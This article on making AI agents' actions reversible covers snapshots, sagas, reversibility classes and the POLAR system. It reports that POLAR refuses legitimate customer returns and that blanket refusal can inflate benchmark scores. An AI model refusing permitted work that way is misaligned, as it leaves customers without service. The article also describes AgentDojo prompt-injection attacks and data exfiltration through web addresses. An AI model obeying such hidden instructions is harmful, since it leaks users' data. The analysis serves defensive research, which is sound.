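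Soft delete doesn't help when an agent overwrites a file, because the old contents never go to the trash. A snapshot taken before the change preserves them. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system that copies the affected file or setting before every overwrite, deletion or configuration change. The agent cannot alter the copies, and the user can restore one with a single command.

By default the system keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days, which is plenty for an agent that changes a few files a day. But the clean-up that a developer reported on Reddit in September allegedly deleted about 468 files a second. If the software saved one copy per file and discarded the oldest first, it would start losing copies after about a fifth of a second. Applying the limit to whole tasks instead of single files would avoid this, but it would need more storage.

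### Holding periods

Gmail's Undo Send works by delaying the message. After the user clicks send, Gmail holds the message for 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings, and shows an Undo button that cancels it. Once the time is up, Gmail sends the message and the button disappears.

A holding period lets someone cancel a message before anyone receives it, which can prevent a disclosure that a snapshot couldn't reverse. A few seconds can be enough when a person has just clicked send and is still at the screen. When an agent sends the message, its owner may be asleep, so it makes more sense to hold the message until they next open the app.

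The harm from delaying a message also varies. An hour's delay makes no difference to a monthly report but makes a login code useless, so a product needs different delay periods for different types of messages.

### The saga

Some tasks change several systems one after another, and no single database can cancel all the changes. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method for such tasks called a saga, in which developers pair each step with a compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the third, second and first, in that order.

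Suppose a heating company's customer has moved house and wants a boiler inspection at the new address. An agent carries out four steps:

| Step | Compensating step | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the engineer's job sheet, a file | Put the saved version back | Nothing, if nobody has used or edited the sheet since |
| Update the address in the customer's record | Write the old address back | An entry in the change history |
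| Book an appointment | Cancel it | A cancellation fee |
| Email the customer a confirmation | Send a correction | A customer who has already taken the morning off work |

Undoing steps in reverse order matters when one step relies on another. For example, if the booking refers to the customer's record, the software should cancel the booking before it undoes changes to the record.

The agent should send the email last because its compensation is the weakest. Suppose the file edit and the record update each fail 1% of the time, and the booking fails 5% of the time. If the agent sends the email first, at least one later step will fail about 7% of the time (1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95), and the customer will have confirmation of a visit that the company isn't going to make. If the email comes last, none of those failures causes a false confirmation. If the email itself fails, the software can try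 again.

The booking comes third for the same reason. If it came first, a failed file edit could leave the company paying a cancellation fee. In general, the steps hardest to compensate for should come as late as the task allows.

A saga only starts compensating when the software detects a failure. If the agent books the wrong Tuesday, all four steps still succeed and the customer receives an email with the wrong date. The compensating steps can also fail, for instance if the booking system is offline, so the software has to keep retrying them. Each one must therefore be safe to run twice, or a customer might get two refunds.

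Somebody also has to write the compensating steps. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, in which a language model writes them while planning the task. This saves developers work, but a mistake in a compensating step may go unnoticed until the software runs it.

### Five classes of reversibility

Software needs a measure of how far each action can be undone to put the steps in the right order or identify which ones need a person's approval. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a scale called Reversibility Classes and a program that applies it to an agent's tool calls.

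| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step with a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
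| R4, irreversible | Impossible, as with disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act alone |

The program's simpler default asks for approval in classes R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent's existing rules.

An action qualifies for R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can already restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The deletion of PocketOS's data failed the second condition because only Railway could restore the surviving copy.

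A call gets the class of its most serious effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4. The details of a call can lower its class. For example, a preview of a file edit is R0, although the edit is not. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that rules for lowering a class check for a specific safe form, not just the absence of dangerous words. A database query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

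They used AI to help label 536 tools from 20 MCP servers:

| Class | Tools |
|---|---|
| R0 | 333 |
| R1 | 31 |
| R2 | 18 |
| R3 | 39 |
| R4 | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in R4 and 15% are in R1. These figures count each tool once, however often agents use it, so they are compatible with Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. An agent may read hundreds of files for every message it sends.

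### How reliable the labels are

All the labels are still drafts, and only Sufi, one of the two authors, has reviewed a sample of them. He rated 148 tools, but for 139 of them he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Even so, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft labels. He put 67 tools in a higher class and six in a lower one.

The disagreement was greatest in R1. The sample included all 31 tools with that label, and he left just one of them there, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. He kept 30 of the 34 sampled R4 tools where they were. The labels therefore seem much less reliable for actions that supposedly can be undone than for those that can't. Errors in R1 are also more dangerous, because an agent may make an R1 change first and mention it later.

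Part of the problem is that the definitions leave room for interpretation. For example, changing a shared calendar entry may automatically notify everyone invited. The written rules classify the change only by whether the entry can be restored, but a reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure will choose R4.

MCP already lets a tool's developer mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their own label for 118 of them. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask before acting. The marks would have skipped a prompt that the labels required for 20 tools and added one for the other 41. Nobody has checked the labels independently, so it is unclear which method was right more often. But the marks can't show whether an action can be compensated for, so they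 can't distinguish a booking with a small cancellation fee from one that can't be cancelled.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested their program on recordings of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The recordings came from two public benchmarks. In one of them, AgentDojo, some of the material the agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. For each recorded call, the researchers noted whether the program would have asked for approval.

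Of the 2,158 runs, 949 contained an attack, and the attack succeeded in 47. In 29 of those, the researchers could tell which action had done the harm. They compared their program with a simple rule that requires confirmation before the agent writes or sends anything but lets it read freely.

| | Simple rule | Reversibility Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that would have triggered a prompt, out of 29 | 18 | 29 |
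| Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs | 1,895 | 1,904 |

The program includes a guard that tracks the session. Once the agent has read any data, the guard assigns every call that could send data out to R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. In this test, those calls included opening a web page. The precaution is reasonable, since an agent that has read a private message can put its text in a web address, which the site's owner will then see.

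All 11 additional catches depend on that choice, and all came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. When the researchers treated opening a web page as ordinary reading, the program caught 18 of the 29, the same as the simple rule. So the replay is good evidence for watching what an agent does on the web after it has read private data, but it provides little evidence about whether five classes work better than two.

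The total rose by only nine prompts across 1,209 runs, but the increase was concentrated in the 21 harmless Slack runs, where prompts rose from 34 to 47 (38%). Elsewhere the number stayed the same or fell slightly. Someone who used an agent mainly for chat and web research would notice the difference and might start approving prompts out of habit.

A prompt would have stopped these attacks only if a person had refused it. No one saw any prompts in the replay, and the agent never had to respond to a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that their results don't show that harm would be lower in actual use.

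The replay offers little evidence that undo would greatly reduce the number of prompts. The researchers simulated saving a copy of a private file before the agent added text to it, so the change could be undone. This removed one of 1,904 prompts. However, the benchmarks contained few suitable file changes, and undo might remove many more prompts for a coding agent that edits files all day.

### How restoring an old copy erases later work

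Suppose software saves a copy of a proposal at 9:00, just before an agent changes a price in the first paragraph. At 9:30 a colleague adds a new paragraph at the end. At 10:00 somebody notices the wrong price and restores the copy, which corrects the price but deletes the colleague's paragraph. A test that only compared the restored file with the original would still pass.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with four small text files and three ways of recovering them. The results were the same for all four files:

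| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Recovers the file | Recovers the file | Recovers the file |
| A later edit to another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| A later edit to the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

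A three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the file as it is now. The first two versions differ by the agent's changes, and the last two by everyone else's. The software can reverse the agent's changes and keep the rest if the two sets don't overlap, but a person has to decide what to keep if they do.

Databases have the same problem. In one experiment with SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and somebody later added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to exactly its earlier state but also destroyed the new row.

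For a changed value, a condition can prevent this. If the agent replaced the address "4 Mill Lane" with "9 High Street", the undo command can be

`UPDATE customers SET address = '4 Mill Lane' WHERE id = 7 AND address = '9 High Street'`

A conditional undo changes nothing if somebody has since entered a third address, because its condition is then false. In the experiments, it restored the old value when nobody else had changed the row, and it left later corrections in place.

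The software needs the old value to write this command. SQLite's own `ROLLBACK` command couldn't undo the change here because the tool had made it final before reporting back to the agent.

Undoing a Git commit (a saved set of changes) failed in two situations. In the first, a colleague made a commit after the agent did. The usual command for undoing the latest commit then removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. In the second, the agent's commit completed a merge of two versions of the project. The undo restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled the commit tool R1, and they found an exception to that label in their experiment.

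Whether closing a browser tab is reversible depends on the browser and the type of text editor, so a single label of "reversible" or "irreversible" won't be right in every case. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost the text in a rich-text editor, the kind that allows bold type and links.

The researchers chose these situations to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general. They also made the edits one after another, so the tests would have missed any failures that happen when a colleague saves a change while the software is restoring a file.

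### Looking for a way back before acting

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, doesn't stop at a fixed label for each tool. Before the agent changes anything, it looks for a sequence of further calls that would reverse the change:

1. A person writes down in advance how the effects of each tool can be reversed, if at all.
2. When the agent proposes a change, the software works out the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls.
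3. It searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse the change in that state.
4. It scores each reversing step from 0 to 1 and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step.
5. It refuses the change if it finds no sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

An exact reversal scores w, the author's confidence in that entry. A reversal that leaves a lasting loss scores w × (1 − c), where c is the size of the loss. If w is 0.95 and a cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the booking goes ahead. With a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76 and the software blocks the booking. Anything that sends information outside scores 0, so the email would give the whole boiler task a score of 0, even though the other three steps are fairly easy to reverse.

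Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran each combination 150 times and measured the average reward for completing tasks correctly, from 0 to 1. POLAR improved the average in eight of the 18 combinations. These four show the range:

| Model and task | Without POLAR | With POLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 0.291 | 0.473 |
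| Qwen3-8B, airline | 0.351 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, airline | 0.660 | 0.541 |
| gpt-oss-120B, shop | 0.455 | 0.213 |

The gains came mostly from weaker models on airline tasks. The two strongest models did worse with POLAR on both airline and shop tasks.

The shop results probably reflect a basic problem with refusing irreversible actions. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges there, including 150 attempted returns by gpt-oss-120B alone. A customer who asks to return a pair of shoes wants to return them, even if the return can't be undone. Asking the customer to confirm would make more sense than refusing. POLAR has a mode that does this, but its developers have no reliable results for it.

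It is also doubtful whether the search itself helped on the airline tasks. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the developers allowed only exact reversals. The airline's tools have none, so the software refused nearly every change. The average reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full search. Refusing almost everything can raise the score if the correct response to many requests is to change nothing, as when a passenger asks for a refund that the rules don't allow. Until POLAR clearly does better than refusing nearly every change, there is little reason to write out the reversals for every tool.

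POLAR never runs the reversing sequence either, so it can approve a change by relying on an undo that wouldn't work. The Git experiments suggest this is a real risk, since the standard undo for a commit failed in two fairly ordinary situations. A developer could reduce the risk by running each reversal on test data and checking that it also preserves later changes.

### The limit of rollback

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) consider what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working. If the new request conflicts with a step the agent has already taken, the consequences depend on the type of step. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, and an exactly reversible step takes only the effort of reversing it. A compensable step always leaves some loss, and after an irreversible one the agent can no longer fully meet the new request.

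Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it's useful. A more capable model still can't unsend an email, so developers can reduce the harm only by changing the tools or the order of the work, for instance by adding a way to cancel or moving irreversible steps to the end.

Under the theory, the agent should go back to the point just before the earliest conflicting step that it can't exactly reverse, and keep everything before that. In tests with simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3, this wasted an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 when starting again from scratch. The quality of the results was about the same, with another language model scoring them 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, respectively.

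An agent that knew the final request from the start scored 3.79. Rollback therefore saved a lot of work but didn't make up for starting in the wrong direction. Some of that gap may come from the model handling the change of plan badly rather than from the steps it couldn't undo.

Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi put any message to an outsider in R4. Each classification fits some emails, because a correction can fix a wrong appointment time but can't undo a disclosure. A single label for "send email" has to cover the worse case, so the agent needs approval for every routine confirmation unless its permissions also depend on the recipient and the content.

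Fokou claims that "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible", because the software can save a copy first. He recommends human approval for actions that reach outside the user's own system, such as sending emails, publishing messages and calling other companies' services.

The line is in roughly the right place, but the claim is too strong, because someone outside the system may already have acted on a local change. For example, restoring a payroll file doesn't recover salaries the company has already paid from it.

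### Kept copies and the duty to erase

Every method that keeps old data also keeps data that someone may want deleted. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data in many situations, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. A company that keeps snapshots for a year has to deal with the customer's data in those snapshots as well as in its live database.

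Restoring a database can bring back data that was erased on purpose. Suppose a company takes a snapshot on Monday, erases a customer's record at her request on Wednesday, and restores the snapshot on Friday after an agent damages the database. Her record is now back in the database, and probably nobody will notice. To prevent this, the company can keep a list of erasures outside the snapshots and repeat them after every restoration. The list can consist of customer numbers without names or addresses.

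Another solution is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key. Destroying the key makes the data unreadable in every snapshot, so nobody has to edit old copies. The company has to keep the keys out of those snapshots, so if an agent deletes a key by mistake, no snapshot can restore the data. Deleted keys should therefore have their own holding period before they are destroyed.

Agents that keep memories between sessions make erasure harder, because a customer's details may survive in a summary or a saved note. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works related to such agents and found that researchers concentrate more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or deleting it. They argue that a deletion should carry through to everything the agent derived from the deleted record, and that people should be able to trace what a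 rollback affects.

Erasure and undo both depend on knowing where the copies are. A company that can't list its copies of a customer's record can't reliably erase it and may also struggle to restore it. The two conflict mainly over how long to keep deleted data. A longer retention period lets people undo more mistakes that they notice late, but it also leaves more data for a thief or a careless agent to disclose. For many products, 30 days is a defensible compromise, with longer periods only for data that would be very hard to replace.

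### Whether undo makes people careless

People who know they can undo a mistake may check less carefully. Suppose undo fully repairs a share r of mistakes, and people make g times as many mistakes because they rely on it. The number of lasting mistakes changes by a factor of g × (1 − r), so people are still better off if

g < 1 / (1 − r)

The objection that undo makes people careless is fairly weak for files and database records. If undo repairs 90% of mistakes, people would have to make more than ten times as many before it did more harm than good.

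The concern about compensation is much stronger when people get used to being careless because they can undo mistakes, then carry that habit over to actions that have no undo. Almost none of the harm from a sent email may be reversible, so any extra carelessness adds to the harm. An agent that edits files and sends messages from the same window, with one undo button for both, encourages people to treat both actions as reversible.

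In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface meant to prevent what they call the "illusion of complete reversibility". The interface labels each of the agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows which steps the software can restore and marks the effects the software can't automatically offset.

In a study with 37 participants, people felt more able to recover from mistakes with this interface than with an ordinary chat interface, and they trusted the agent more. The researchers replayed the same actions in both, so the agent was equally reliable in each. The extra trust may have been justified, because participants could see what the software could restore. But it could also mean that a visible undo button made people less careful, and measuring trust can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test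 would include an irreversible mistake and count how many people caught it with each interface.

r can also be lower than users might expect from seeing the button. In automated tests of the same system, the software restored the earlier state in only four of six attempts. At that rate, the threshold for g falls from ten to three. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 22% to 96%, so a team would need many more trial restorations before telling users what they can safely undo.
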